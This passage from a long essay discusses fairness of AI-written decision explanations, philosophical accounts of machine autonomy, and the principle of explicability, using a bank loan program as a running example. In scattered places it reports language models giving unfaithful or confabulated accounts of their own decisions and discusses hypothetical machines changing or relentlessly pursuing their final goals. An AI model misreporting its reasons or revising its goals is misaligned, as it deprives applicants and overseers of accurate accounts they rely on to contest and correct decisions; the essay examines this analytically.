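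The Saudi data provide a clearer test of whether a protected attribute causes such errors. There, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. Younger employees were far more likely than older ones to have this much experience. GPT-4o-mini correctly stated whether the most important factor had helped or hurt for 34% of the younger group and 67% of the older. When the researchers relabelled the young employees as older and changed nothing else, accuracy fell only from 34% to 32%. The errors therefore came from the other facts in the files, not the age label.

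Hiding protected attributes cannot fix these errors and sometimes made them worse. GPT-4o-mini gave false details about women in the Saudi data more often when it was not told their sex, age or health.

Race labels did affect what else the letters included. Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants, and 12% of white ones, that protected attributes such as race had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their figure fell to 10%. The statement was true, but it took up space in a letter limited to 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the factors outside the top three when the model was given their race, and 28.0% when it was not.

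The tone of the letters also changed with gender. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.1's letters averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys. When the researchers relabelled the girls as boys, the girls' average fell to 0.36.

Only the two most accurate models, with protected attributes hidden, showed no significant difference between groups. Even there, samples of 100 could easily miss a small difference. Newer models will probably make fewer errors, but a bank that runs a small model on its own computers to keep applicants' files private may still send less accurate letters.

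### Length, tone and hedging

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) reports much broader differences. Veldanda wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments, each in two versions that differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group. The prompt stated the decision and five models explained it, which gave 400 pairs of explanations. The study therefore did not test how models explain their own decisions.

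Veldanda compared each pair on eight measures, including length, tone, reading level and hedging (words such as "might" and "perhaps"). The differences were highly significant on all eight, which Veldanda takes as evidence of systematic disparities between groups.

The test can't establish that, because Veldanda recorded the absolute difference in each pair, regardless of which person got the higher score. If a woman's explanation is 20 words longer than a man's in one pair and 20 words shorter in the next, the average difference is zero, but the average absolute difference is 20. Veldanda then tested whether absolute differences tend to be above zero, which they will be whenever a new name changes the wording at all.

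The published figures show that the test depends little on bias. If the two explanations differ in all 400 pairs, in any direction and for any reason, the test gives a probability of about 1.4 × 10<sup>−67</sup>. When four of the eight measures tie for the lowest probability, the correction for multiple tests doubles it to 2.7 × 10<sup>−67</sup>, exactly the value Veldanda reports for tone and reading level. The effect sizes can also be large without bias. Veldanda's range from 0.46 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.8 counts as large, but purely random differences, in a bell curve around zero, would score 1.32.

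A fair test would need a baseline, such as the difference between explanations for two white women with different names. Veldanda does not report one.

A second analysis is more informative because it keeps the direction of the differences. Of its 25 comparisons, four were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. Explanations given to women were on average 17 words longer than those given to men and contained more distinct reasons. Muslims received fewer distinct reasons than Christians, in harder language, but this result rests on only eight scenarios. No measure differed significantly by race, and tone did not differ significantly for any group. The analysis leaves out hedging, so it provides no evidence that models hedge more with one group than another.

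Alibaba's Qwen3 32B had by far the largest differences in explanation length, sometimes writing fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. Veldanda capped each response at 512 tokens and deleted any reasoning text before measuring length. If the reasoning used most of those tokens, little room would have been left for the explanation, regardless of whom it was about.

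Veldanda also told two models to ignore personal characteristics or to explain equally well for everyone. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length, tone or hedging. Veldanda suspects that training has built these inequalities into the models, but the differences could also be ordinary variation in wording, which such instructions wouldn't remove.

### What explanations do to people's judgments of fairness

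In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations help people notice unfairness. They trained one model on the COMPAS records and another on a version adjusted to reduce racial bias. The two models were about equally accurate. Each of 160 online workers read about six defendants, saw a prediction and an explanation for each, and rated on a seven-point scale how fairly the software had made each prediction.

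The ratings reflected real differences in fairness. People gave lower scores to the model trained on the original records and to cases where changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction.

The style of explanation also mattered. Some participants saw how heavily the model weighed each factor in general. Others saw what would have changed the particular prediction, such as that the model would have rated a defendant named Nolan unlikely to reoffend if he had been white. This second style exposed unfair cases better, although all the styles described the same models. A company could therefore get better ratings for a discriminatory decision by choosing the general style, even if its explanation was accurate.

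Even the most revealing explanation led participants to rate the biased model as less fair than the adjusted one only if they objected to using race to predict crime. It did not have this effect on the roughly one third who considered using race fair or neutral. General explanations also raised the fairness ratings of people who already trusted machine learning.

*On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making* (Schöffer, 2023) reports an online study in which people viewed a system more favourably when they received more information about it, with everything else held equal. More information can therefore make a system seem fairer without making it fairer, and Schöffer warns that designers could exploit this to win trust for problematic systems. But results from Dodge and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the content of the information, since telling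 people that race had decided a case lowered their ratings.

Explanations also influence people who can overrule a system. In another of Schöffer's experiments, people followed or overrode the AI's recommendations differently depending on whether the explanation showed that the AI had used sensitive information, such as gender. This difference made the final decisions fairer in one case and less fair in the other. A bank that relies on loan officers to catch unfair refusals would need to test the decisions they make after reading the explanations, because the officers' opinion of the system's fairness could be misleading.

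## Whether autonomy requires the ability to give reasons

A loan officer needs to know a program's reasons to decide whether to overrule it. Hooker and Tae Wan Kim argue in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* that reasons are part of autonomy itself, and that a truly autonomous machine cannot act unethically.

### From reasons to ethics

Their argument has four steps:

1. An action is autonomous if the agent's reasons for it can explain it.
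2. Reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent.
3. Ethical principles are simply conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent.
4. An autonomous action therefore cannot be unethical.

The first step depends on a distinction between action and mere behaviour. The only sensible explanation of a mosquito's bite is chemical and biological, because nobody supposes that the mosquito thought about biting. A hiccup also has causes but no reasons. When someone holds their breath to stop hiccups, the behaviour has causes in the brain, but the person also has reasons for it. They find hiccups annoying and have heard that this works. Hooker and Kim count behaviour as action only if it can be explained by both causes and reasons. The reasons have to be coherent and reasonably attributable to the agent, but they don't have to be good.

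The third step introduces ethics by assuming that a reason's validity cannot depend on who holds it. Someone who lies because it is convenient must accept that convenience justifies lying for everyone. But if everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve its purpose. This leads to the *generalization principle*, which requires that an agent be able to believe rationally that its reasons are consistent with everyone who has them acting the same way.

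The principle allows some lies. Office workers in Amsterdam told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank's family was, although the family was hiding in the building. They lied to avoid giving the family away, and lying would achieve that even if everyone in their position lied and the police believed none of them.

It is harder to accept that an agent with incoherent reasons has not acted at all. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) discusses a thief who steals a watch from an open display because the thief wants one and can get away with it. If everyone did this, shops would install security and nobody would get away with it, so the thief's reasons fail the test. By the four-step argument, the theft is mere behaviour, like a hiccup. Most people would say that the thief acted freely and did wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal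 Autonomy* (2002) takes the more usual view that people can govern themselves without appreciating the difference between right and wrong.

Hooker and Kim can reply that they use "explain" in a stricter sense. But then the conclusion that autonomous machines are ethical comes partly from the definition. A machine that stole watches from a shop would count as independent but not autonomous, and it would do the same harm.

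### What a machine would have to supply

In this theory, agents act on *action plans*, which are rules of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". Ordinary software can follow such rules, but a truly autonomous machine would also have to write them. Since a plan includes the reasons for the action, the machine must be able to give a coherent reason for everything it does. Hooker and Kim conclude that explainability is part of what it means for a machine to be autonomous.

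On this view, the output of a neural network is a cause of a robot's behaviour, not a reason for it. Similarly, if a driver simply avoids a bridge after an accident there, the memory of the accident is only a cause. The avoidance counts as an action if the driver explains that crossing the bridge is unpleasant because it makes them nervous, even if the bridge is perfectly safe.

When the bank's program refuses an applicant whose score is below the cutoff, the score causes the refusal but is not a reason for it. To have a reason, the program would need something like "people with this income usually can't keep up the repayments", and it would have to work out whether that reason generalises. To do that, it would need factual beliefs about how other lenders and borrowers would react, and the ability to use those beliefs in thought experiments.

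Hooker and Kim's 2018 paper *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* treats machines as autonomous only in the limited sense that they run without constant human control, and applies the ethical tests to the programmer rather than to the machine. Hooker and Kim expect a machine that is autonomous in a fuller sense to be extremely difficult to build, and they don't claim that anyone should build one.

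*Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence*, a proposal for measuring progress towards general AI, also makes explanation a component of autonomy, but for a practical reason. If an agent sets its own goals, people need to be able to inspect and regulate those goals.

### The ambulance's siren

Suppose a self-driving ambulance turns on its siren and lights whenever this would shorten the trip, even if there is no emergency. The test goes as follows:

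1. State the plan: "If siren and lights would make the trip faster, use them."
2. Imagine that every ambulance follows this plan.
3. Ask whether the reason still holds. Other drivers would start to ignore sirens, so using one would no longer make the trip faster.

The plan fails. Kim and colleagues write the test in logical notation:

◇<sub>a</sub> P( ∀x ( C(x) ⇒<sub>x</sub> A(x) ) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a) )

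C stands for the reasons and A for the action, and C(x) ⇒<sub>x</sub> A(x) means that agent x takes those reasons to justify that action. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇<sub>a</sub> means "agent a can rationally believe that". The whole formula requires that a can rationally believe that everyone could have this plan while a's own reasons still apply and a acts on them. Whether a can believe this depends on empirical facts, such as how drivers would respond if they heard sirens all day.

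A designer could try to get around the test by writing very narrow rules. One might cover only non-emergency trips from X to Y between 9 and 10 am by route Z, with similar rules for every other journey and hour. Each rule would pass because such trips are too rare to affect what other drivers do. Hooker and Kim reply that none of these rules states the real reason, which is to get patients there faster.

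Hooker and Kim's earlier paper makes this a formal requirement. A plan must be *maximal*, meaning as general as possible while still describing the agent's reasoning correctly. They imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren to avoid being late for a meeting with the boss. If the driver would also use it when late to collect the children from day care, the boss is not part of the reason, and the plan to test is a general one about being on time.

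### A lender that refuses by postcode

Suppose a lender reduces its losses by refusing everyone who lives in a postcode where more than 15% of borrowers default. Sixty percent of applicants from group B live in these postcodes, compared with 10% of applicants from group A. The rule doesn't mention either group, but it rejects applicants from group B at six times the rate for group A. This is indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage.

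If every lender followed this plan, people in those postcodes could no longer borrow, but each lender would still avoid the losses. Lenders would still have their reason for refusing, so the plan passes the test. They might even have a stronger reason if local businesses closed for lack of credit and more residents fell behind on their debts.

An ambulance siren works only while few ambulances abuse it, whereas refusing a loan protects the lender whatever other lenders do. The generalization principle is therefore good at detecting people who exploit the restraint of others, but discrimination usually doesn't depend on anyone's restraint. A lender that openly refused everyone of a certain religion because it didn't want to deal with them would also satisfy the principle.

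The result depends on how the lender words its reason. If the reason is that *recent* records show many defaults in a postcode, the plan would arguably fail, because if every lender refused applicants from that postcode, eventually nobody there would have recent records. A lender willing to rely on old records would pass.

The principle would rule out lying about the reason for a refusal, but it would permit the refusal itself. A lender might refuse people because of their postcode but blame their debts in the letter, so that they don't complain. The lie works only if applicants trust refusal letters, and they would stop trusting them if every lender did the same.

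The requirement that plans be maximal makes it harder for a lender to pass with a narrowly worded rule. Suppose 20% of borrowers default in each of two postcodes. Most residents of the first belong to group A and most residents of the second to group B, and a lender refuses only people from the second. The lender might have a separate rule for each postcode, each citing the default rate. But Hooker and Kim also require an agent's reasons to be sufficient, so that the agent acts whenever they apply. This lender approves people from the first postcode despite the same default rate, so the default rate cannot be its whole reason for refusing people from the second. If the postcodes differ in no other way, the residents' group must be part of the reason.

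That exposes direct discrimination hidden behind a neutral rule. It doesn't help with the lender that has a 15% limit. That lender would refuse people from both postcodes, and the default rate really is its reason for refusing them.

Kim and colleagues have two further principles. One forbids interfering with another agent's plans without consent, but refusing a loan to an applicant who plans to buy a house *if* she gets the loan leaves that plan intact. The other requires an agent to choose whichever permitted action it can rationally expect to produce the most total welfare. This might rule out the 15% limit if assessing residents one by one would do more good. But if reliable residents lost 50 units of welfare under the limit and everyone else gained 60, the principle would favour the limit, because it counts only total welfare, regardless of who loses. They mention an alternative principle,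 maximising the welfare of the worst-off, which could give a different result.

Kim and colleagues attribute most algorithmic bias to learning from biased human data, and want to judge systems that learn this way by independently justified ethical principles. To judge the postcode rule, they would need a principle about how to treat groups.

A trained model has no list of reasons to test, so Kim and colleagues want the part of a system that makes ethically relevant decisions to consist of rules. They also suggest extracting approximate rules from a trained model, but the fairwashing experiments showed that such rules can understate the model's unfairness.

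### Autonomy without reasons

Many engineers would reject the argument at its first step. Hooker and Kim themselves quote a widely cited 1996 definition, by which an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. California's law on self-driving vehicles requires only that the technology can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. Neither definition mentions reasons. The bank's program could be autonomous by the California standard even if nobody could find out why it makes the decisions it does.

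Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, define a robot's autonomy as the ability to operate without external intervention, and they look for appropriate responses to a wide variety of situations. They also want robots to explain themselves, but their reason is to build trust. A robot that learns from experience may be impossible to predict beforehand or explain afterwards. In their view, this makes it harder to trust and may make it more responsible for what it does. They mention AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a champion at the board game Go. Its developers had difficulty explaining some of its brilliant moves but had no doubt that AlphaGo had chosen them.

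Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, treats autonomy as a matter of degree and measures it by control. Following the philosopher Margaret Boden, Wheeler asks about three things:

- how far the system's own experience has shaped its behaviour;
- how far its mechanisms arose within it, and not from an outside design;
- how far it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them.

A loan model trained on past cases has some autonomy of the first kind and perhaps none of the third. Reflection would make the model more autonomous, but it can have some autonomy without reflection. Wheeler worries about opaque networks because they sometimes classify things in ways that people would not. That is a reason for a bank to hesitate before handing over control, but it doesn't show that a network with control lacks autonomy.

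Part of this dispute is about what "autonomy" means. Hooker and Kim agree that independent machines exist and can be dangerous, and the engineers can agree that few of these machines have reasons of their own. The two sides disagree in substance about whether a machine with such reasons would be safe, and the postcode rule suggests that it might not be.

### A machine that chooses its own goal

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds the engineers' sense of autonomy "oddly weak". It covers a self-driving car that chooses its route, even though its makers chose its purpose. Totschnig takes full autonomy to mean choosing one's own final goal.

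Several writers on the long-term risks of AI, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argue that no rational machine would change its final goal. They reason that a rational agent judges every option by its current goal, and abandoning that goal would make the goal less likely to be achieved. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine built to make paper clips keeps going until it has turned the entire universe into paper clips.

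Totschnig answers that the meaning of a goal depends on what the agent knows, so it can change as the agent learns. If a machine built to make paper clips has used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it together, it is unclear whether the bent wires it produces are still paper clips. Totschnig also argues that an agent with a general understanding of the world would know that goals need some justification, and would adopt only those that seemed valid in light of its values.

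A bank's program built to minimise defaults might change its goal in two ways. It could question whether a payment that went missing through the bank's own error counts as a default. Or it could agree with Kusner and colleagues that defaults can result from past injustice, and conclude that minimising them is the wrong goal.

Such a program would have to respond to reasons, but it would not have to state them. Totschnig thinks a superhuman AI might see the world in ways stranger than anything in human history. It could therefore be fully autonomous and completely inscrutable. Totschnig also leaves open whether it would be ethical, and whether the law it gave itself would include respect for human beings.

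Totschnig thought that the systems of 2020 kept their goals because they had information about only one domain, such as road traffic. Language models contain information about many domains, so his explanation no longer covers every system, although this breadth is not evidence that a model questions its goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020), a reply from computer science, distinguishes the fixed quantity that a system maximises from a goal in the ordinary, more abstract sense. A bank's program could therefore write that it now aims to repair past injustice while still minimising defaults.

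### Endorsing one's own motives

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that persons are distinctive because they care which of their desires move them. Someone may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt calls an agent without such higher-order wishes a *wanton*. A wanton can be clever about getting what it wants, but doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. An unwilling addict wants not to act on the desire for the drug, but takes it anyway. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain that on Frankfurt's account this addict's will is not free, because it is not the will the addict wants to have.

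A program could give a reason for every refusal and still be a wanton. For example, "I refused because a default was likely, and I minimise defaults" is a coherent reason, but it includes no judgement about whether minimising defaults is good.

Christine Korsgaard gave a fuller account of reflection in her Tanner Lectures on Human Values, *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). People can step back from an impulse and ask whether it is really a reason to act. For Korsgaard, calling it a reason means that it has survived this scrutiny. It survives if the person could adopt acting on it as a law, which depends partly on the identity the person values, for example as a friend, a member of a religion or a member of humanity.

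Reflection can therefore stop an action, which giving reasons alone does not do. A program can refuse an applicant first and produce its reasons afterwards, and the refusal will stand however poor they are. On Korsgaard's account, an agent scrutinizes a motive before acting on it and must reject the motive if it fails. Lewis and Sarkadi's reflective layer is similar, except that people supply its norms. Korsgaard also denies that introspection gives certain knowledge of one's own mind, so self-government can't depend on flawless self-reports.

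Thomas Nagel, replying to Korsgaard in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asks why a self that reflects has to decide anything at all. A fairness monitor, for example, can track a bank's approval rates all year without endorsing or rejecting a single decision, so a system that observes itself does not necessarily govern itself.

Hooker and Kim cite Korsgaard in support of the link between autonomy and ethics, but her lectures make that link less direct than the four steps do. She distinguishes the requirement to act on some law from the moral law, which covers all rational beings. An egoist, who treats self-interest as a law, meets that requirement, and so does someone who treats every passing desire as a reason. Similarly, a program whose only law was the bank's profit could govern itself strictly and still lend unjustly. Korsgaard needs a further argument, about how people should think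 of themselves, to reach moral obligation.

Endorsing one's own motives may not be enough for autonomy, since upbringing can produce the endorsement. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose society has taught her that women should be subordinate to men, and who approves of her own submissiveness when she reflects on it. Requiring her to examine the values behind that approval would start an endless regress, because she would then have to examine the values behind that examination too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later tried to stop this regress by asking only that people be satisfied with their motives, meaning that they feel no restlessness or resistance.

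The woman may well be satisfied. Developers could also train a program to approve of its lending rules and never show resistance to them. A bank could test whether the approval meant anything by showing the program evidence that a rule was unfair and seeing whether it still approved.

### When people give the wrong reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly all the shoppers denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer their reasons from general ideas about what influences a choice, much as an onlooker would. Psychologists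 call it *confabulation* when people invent such explanations without meaning to deceive. Language models' reports about themselves have similar faults.

If autonomy required people to know what caused their choices, these shoppers would not have been autonomous, and neither would anyone else much of the time. That requirement seems too strict. Those who equate autonomy with independence can point out that nobody controlled the shoppers' choices, but Hooker and Kim need a different answer.

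Kim and colleagues distinguish reasons from psychological causes. They define reasons as considerations that an agent consciously uses to justify a choice. For example, a shopper might choose a pair of stockings for its fine knit, while its position causes the choice in the same way that brain chemistry does. The shopper is wrong about the cause but has still acted for a reason.

This defence seems to allow any fluent rationalisation, such as the letter that cites debts when the postcode decided the outcome. A plan to refuse people with high debts generalises, so if causes don't matter, it is hard to say what is wrong with the letter.

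If reasons must be sufficient, a program that refuses someone because of high debts must refuse everyone with debts that high. If the bank's log shows that the program approved people from other postcodes with the same debts and otherwise similar files, debts were not its full reason, and the letter misstates its plan. To establish this, an auditor needs the log as well as the letter, but does not need to look inside the program.

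The drawback of this answer is that it makes the distinction between causes and reasons much weaker. Checking whether an agent acts whenever its stated reason applies is close to the erasure test, which looks for what caused a decision. The shoppers also fail this check, because all four pairs had the same knit, so a fine knit cannot have been a sufficient reason to prefer the pair on the right.

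Hooker and Kim could accept that picking the stockings was mere behaviour. They regard people as agents because people are capable of action, and people keep that capacity even though some of what they do, such as hiccuping or choosing stockings this way, is not action. But by that standard, a machine could also be an agent even if it produced some outputs without any reason. A bank may still want a reason for every refusal, but it would have to justify that demand by what it owes applicants, because autonomy doesn't require it.

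A weaker condition fits people better. It requires only that their choices respond to reasons, whether or not they can report those reasons. A shopper who would put the stockings back after finding a hole in them is responding to a reason. A bank can test its program similarly by correcting a wrong debt figure and checking whether the decision changes as it should. Hooker and Kim say that an autonomous machine must be "reasons-responsive", but they equate this with being able to give a coherent reason. The stockings experiment suggests that people can have one ability without the other. Stating a reason is still useful because other people can then challenge it.

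Even an accurate and coherent reason can be unjust, as with the lender that refuses everyone from postcodes with many defaults. Kim and colleagues can reply that their principles are only necessary conditions and may not be the only ones, so a plan can satisfy them without being ethical. This is a fair defence of the test, but it leaves a gap in the original argument, because an autonomous machine is bound to be ethical only if *every* ethical principle is a condition of coherence. Someone would have to show that the rule against indirect discrimination is such a condition. It is hard to see what the contradiction would be, since the lender can state its reason openly, apply it to every applicant and recommend it to all its competitors.

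## Whether every automated decision must be explicable

If a program can be autonomous without giving reasons, a demand for reasons must be based on what the bank owes the people its program decides about. The best-known version of that demand is the principle of explicability. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) arrived at it in *AI4People* by comparing six sets of AI principles, including one from a committee of the British House of Lords and one from an association that includes technology companies.

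The six documents contained 47 principles. Many fitted under four headings that ethicists already use in medicine: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. All six documents also mention the need to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone to account for them, which did not fit under these headings. Floridi and colleagues made this a fifth principle, which combines the questions "how does it work?" and "who is responsible for the way it works?"

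A small fraction of humanity designs AI systems that affect nearly everyone else. Often only experts can follow how these systems work, and sometimes even they can't. Explicability is supposed to make the other four principles usable. For example, people should be able to choose which decisions to hand to a machine and to take them back. To choose well, they need to know how the machine would act in their place. Floridi and colleagues therefore want a machine's independence to be limited and reversible, like that of an autopilot that the pilot can switch off.

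Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, shows what can go wrong when people don't know how a model makes its predictions. A model that predicts deaths from pneumonia learned to rate patients with asthma as lower risk. They had died less often in the training data because hospitals had given them intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send these patients home. Doctors who could see this rule would correct it, but an opaque model might contain other mistakes that nobody has noticed.

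Some critics reply that the four older principles already require doctors to explain themselves, so a fifth is unnecessary. Adams answers that a principle can be useful even if it only serves the others. For a bank, what the principle requires matters more than this dispute. A bank could know how a program acts in general without having a reason for each of its decisions. Floridi and colleagues also want individuals to be able to get a clear explanation of socially significant decisions, which goes further than general knowledge.

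### Teachers dismissed on a score

In 2010 the public school system in Washington, DC, dismissed teachers who scored in roughly the bottom 2% on an evaluation system called IMPACT. The next year it dismissed those in roughly the bottom 5%. A large part of the score came from a *value-added model*, which estimates how much a teacher has contributed to students' annual test results. That contribution is hard to estimate. According to the American Statistical Association, most studies of such models attribute between 1% and 14% of the variation in test scores to teachers.

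*Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a teacher, Alyson Perschke, whose lessons were so good that her evaluators asked to film her as an example to others. Her value-added score lowered her otherwise flawless rating to average. She wrote to the head of the school system that the result baffled her.

Rubel and colleagues propose a *Reasonable Endorsement Test*. An action is permissible only if it follows principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse, either because the principles fit their own values or because they are fair terms of cooperation. An ineffective teacher might have to accept dismissal under this test, since teachers can endorse a system that judges them on how well they teach. Four factors determine whether people could endorse a decision system, and the right-hand column applies them to the lender.

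| Factor | Washington's teachers | An applicant for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Test results are a poor measure of one teacher's work | The program may refuse people who would repay |
| Responsibility | Poverty and illness lower students' scores | Her neighbours' defaults may count against her |
| Stakes | A teacher can lose a career | She may be unable to buy a home |
| Relative burden | Teachers in poor districts get lower scores | One group may get more of the wrong refusals |

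Opacity is not one of the four factors. Even if the school system had published all of IMPACT's code, teachers would still have had good grounds to reject it. The dismissals are therefore weaker support for explicability than they first appear. Rubel and colleagues give a separate argument about information.

That argument starts from the premise that people use information both to act and to make sense of their lives. The Houston school district dismissed teachers based on a similar score. It refused to correct errors in the data because that would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and changing other teachers' scores. A teacher who understood this could contest the dismissal, or persuade another school that it was not evidence of bad teaching.

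Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move in with her after an accident left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. A screening program flagged a disqualifying criminal record but did not show the manager of her apartment complex what the record was, and the manager turned Mikhail down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. Rubel and colleagues argue that Arroyo had a claim to know the basis for the refusal even if she could no longer change it, because otherwise she could not judge for herself what had happened to her family.

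A person has a claim to information for the purpose of acting on it only if an automated system restricts what she can do, its effects bear heavily on an important part of her life, and the information would help her correct or soften those effects. The claim is stronger if the system is presented as judging her on things she is responsible for, or if it makes errors. Other considerations can outweigh it. Music recommendations and suggested driving routes don't meet these conditions, and insurance premiums are a borderline case. The argument therefore supports explaining many automated decisions, but not all.

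### A perfect system that nobody can plan around

It is easy to argue for explanations when scores are unreliable or records are mistaken. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, asks whether opacity is still objectionable without these faults. In the paper's example, every applicant for a government job fills out a questionnaire, and a program called GOV-1 picks the best candidate more reliably than any person or other program could. The program is fair, people trust it, and anyone can have a rejection reviewed, but nobody knows how it weighs the answers.

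If an opaque system decides who gets government jobs, a student who wants one cannot tell whether to work for higher grades, join an exchange programme or stay in the student union. She also cannot weigh her career against having a family or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what the career requires. Vaassen concludes that even when every decision is correct, opacity can undermine people's autonomy, meaning their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals.

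Vaassen defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. One thing causally explains another if, when the first is changed and other causes are left alone, the second or its probability also changes. Grasping such an explanation requires knowing how inputs affect outputs, but not what happens in between. An explanation listing which nodes in a network were active would be true but useless to an applicant.

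The applicant from group B, whom the lender refused with a score of 0.325, needs 0.45 for a loan. With the same formula, 0.5 × income + 0.25 × postcode, she could get there in several ways:

| What changes | Income | Postcode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.325 |
| Income only | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Postcode only | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

A program that reported only the smallest total change would show higher earnings as her option, but she might find it easier to move. Vaassen therefore recommends giving people a range of realistic options, because the program cannot determine which change is easiest for a particular person.

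This argument is a stronger case for telling people in advance what counts than for explaining decisions to them afterwards. A bank that published its formula would meet much of the demand without explaining any refusals. But publishing a formula can make a program less accurate. If GOV-1 favours exchange students because adventurous people go abroad, studying abroad will no longer indicate adventurousness once everyone does it to get a government job. The government would then have to weigh the quality of its appointments against applicants' ability to plan.

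### Robbins's dilemma

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, agrees that a bank owes an explanation for refusing a loan, but denies that AI as such must be explicable. The argument runs as follows:

1. The purpose of an explanation is to let a person accept, disregard, challenge or overrule a decision. For this, the person needs the considerations that led to it, not a technical account of the network.
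2. The need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it can do, whoever or whatever makes it. Robbins expects a daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but not why she suddenly started dancing. It would be a mistake to demand that all children be explicable.
3. Many AI systems make decisions that need no explanation, so a general requirement would rule out useful systems.
4. If a decision does need an explanation, somebody must be able to check that its considerations are acceptable.
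5. Anyone who already knows which considerations are acceptable can write them into an ordinary program, so there is no need for machine learning.

Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make decisions that require explanations. This rule would be stricter for the bank than the principle Robbins rejects, because it would bar even a machine learning system that explained itself from refusing loans.

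The second step is convincing, but the third is less secure than Robbins's examples suggest. One program monitors emergency calls and flags signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because the operator alone would also have missed any case it fails to flag, but concedes in a note that operators might come to rely on the program, in which case someone could die if it missed a cardiac arrest.

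Another example is a program that decides from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. Robbins says that a positive result simply leads to a biopsy, but a patient whose cancer the program misses does not get one. The stakes are higher than for most loans, so stakes alone cannot explain why a loan refusal needs a reason and a diagnosis does not. A better explanation may be that the doctor and the patient both want the right diagnosis, so the patient mainly needs accuracy, whereas a bank and a loan applicant want different things, so the applicant needs some protection against the bank's judgement.

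### Rejecting bad reasons without listing the good ones

Robbins's own example of a bad explanation suggests that a person can judge a reason without being able to write the rules in advance, contrary to what the fifth step assumes. In the example, a program refuses an applicant a loan because he is short and lives in a neighbourhood of mostly dark-skinned people. A loan officer can reject that explanation immediately, without a complete list of good reasons for refusing loans.

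People can often recognise things they cannot put into words. Robbins gives the example of doctors, who find it difficult to describe what a malignant mole looks like. Loan officers might likewise recognise that a particular reason is sound without being able to write the rule that would have produced it.

Even with a complete list of acceptable considerations, such as income, debts and years in a job, the bank would still have to decide how to combine them, including how many years in a job make up for how much debt. A program can learn those weights from past loans while using only the approved inputs, and the resulting formula can be simple enough to print in a letter. Robbins is thinking mainly of deep neural networks, which are opaque, and contrasts them with rules that people write by hand, but a simple learned formula avoids both halves of the dilemma.

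The hard cases are reasons that nobody has considered, such as the preference of two Gemma models for formally written loan applications. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people. It cites only approved reasons in 900 cases, a banned reason in 20, and something unfamiliar, such as applying at three in the morning, in 80. The bank could handle these refusals in two ways:

| The bank's rule | Program decides alone | Officer decides |
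|---|---|---|
| Accept any reason that is not banned | 980 | 20 |
| Accept only approved reasons | 900 | 100 |

The first rule needs no list of good reasons, but it allows 80 refusals that could rest on a stand-in for a protected attribute. The second rule is safer but needs a list, which can be incomplete because the officer can add to it after examining an unfamiliar reason. Robbins accepts that explanations can reveal new considerations like this, and says people should then write them into an ordinary program. But the bank would have needed a learning system to find these considerations, and would need one again when borrowers' circumstances changed.

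So one can reject bad reasons without listing all the good ones, and the dilemma does not show that explicable machine learning is redundant. It does support the more modest rule that a bank should use a simple program with approved reasons if it predicts repayment almost as well as an opaque one. The simple program's rules are the reasons for its decisions, whereas an explanation of an opaque model may be unfaithful, as Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions showed.

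Hand-written rules can also fail badly. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, describe an automated system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a state-funded caregiver. One question was whether the person had any foot problems. An assessor recorded none for one person because that person was an amputee. The resulting decision would have been easy to explain, but it didn't account for the amputation because the software had no field for it.

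The dilemma also doesn't affect Vaassen's argument. Robbins is discussing explanations for the system's user, such as a loan officer, who has to judge whether a decision was justified. An applicant who wants to know what to change can use an explanation without judging whether it gives a good reason for the decision. Robbins mentions helping applicants in this way as a separate goal, which may sometimes require giving them the explanation.

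### Whether machines face a double standard

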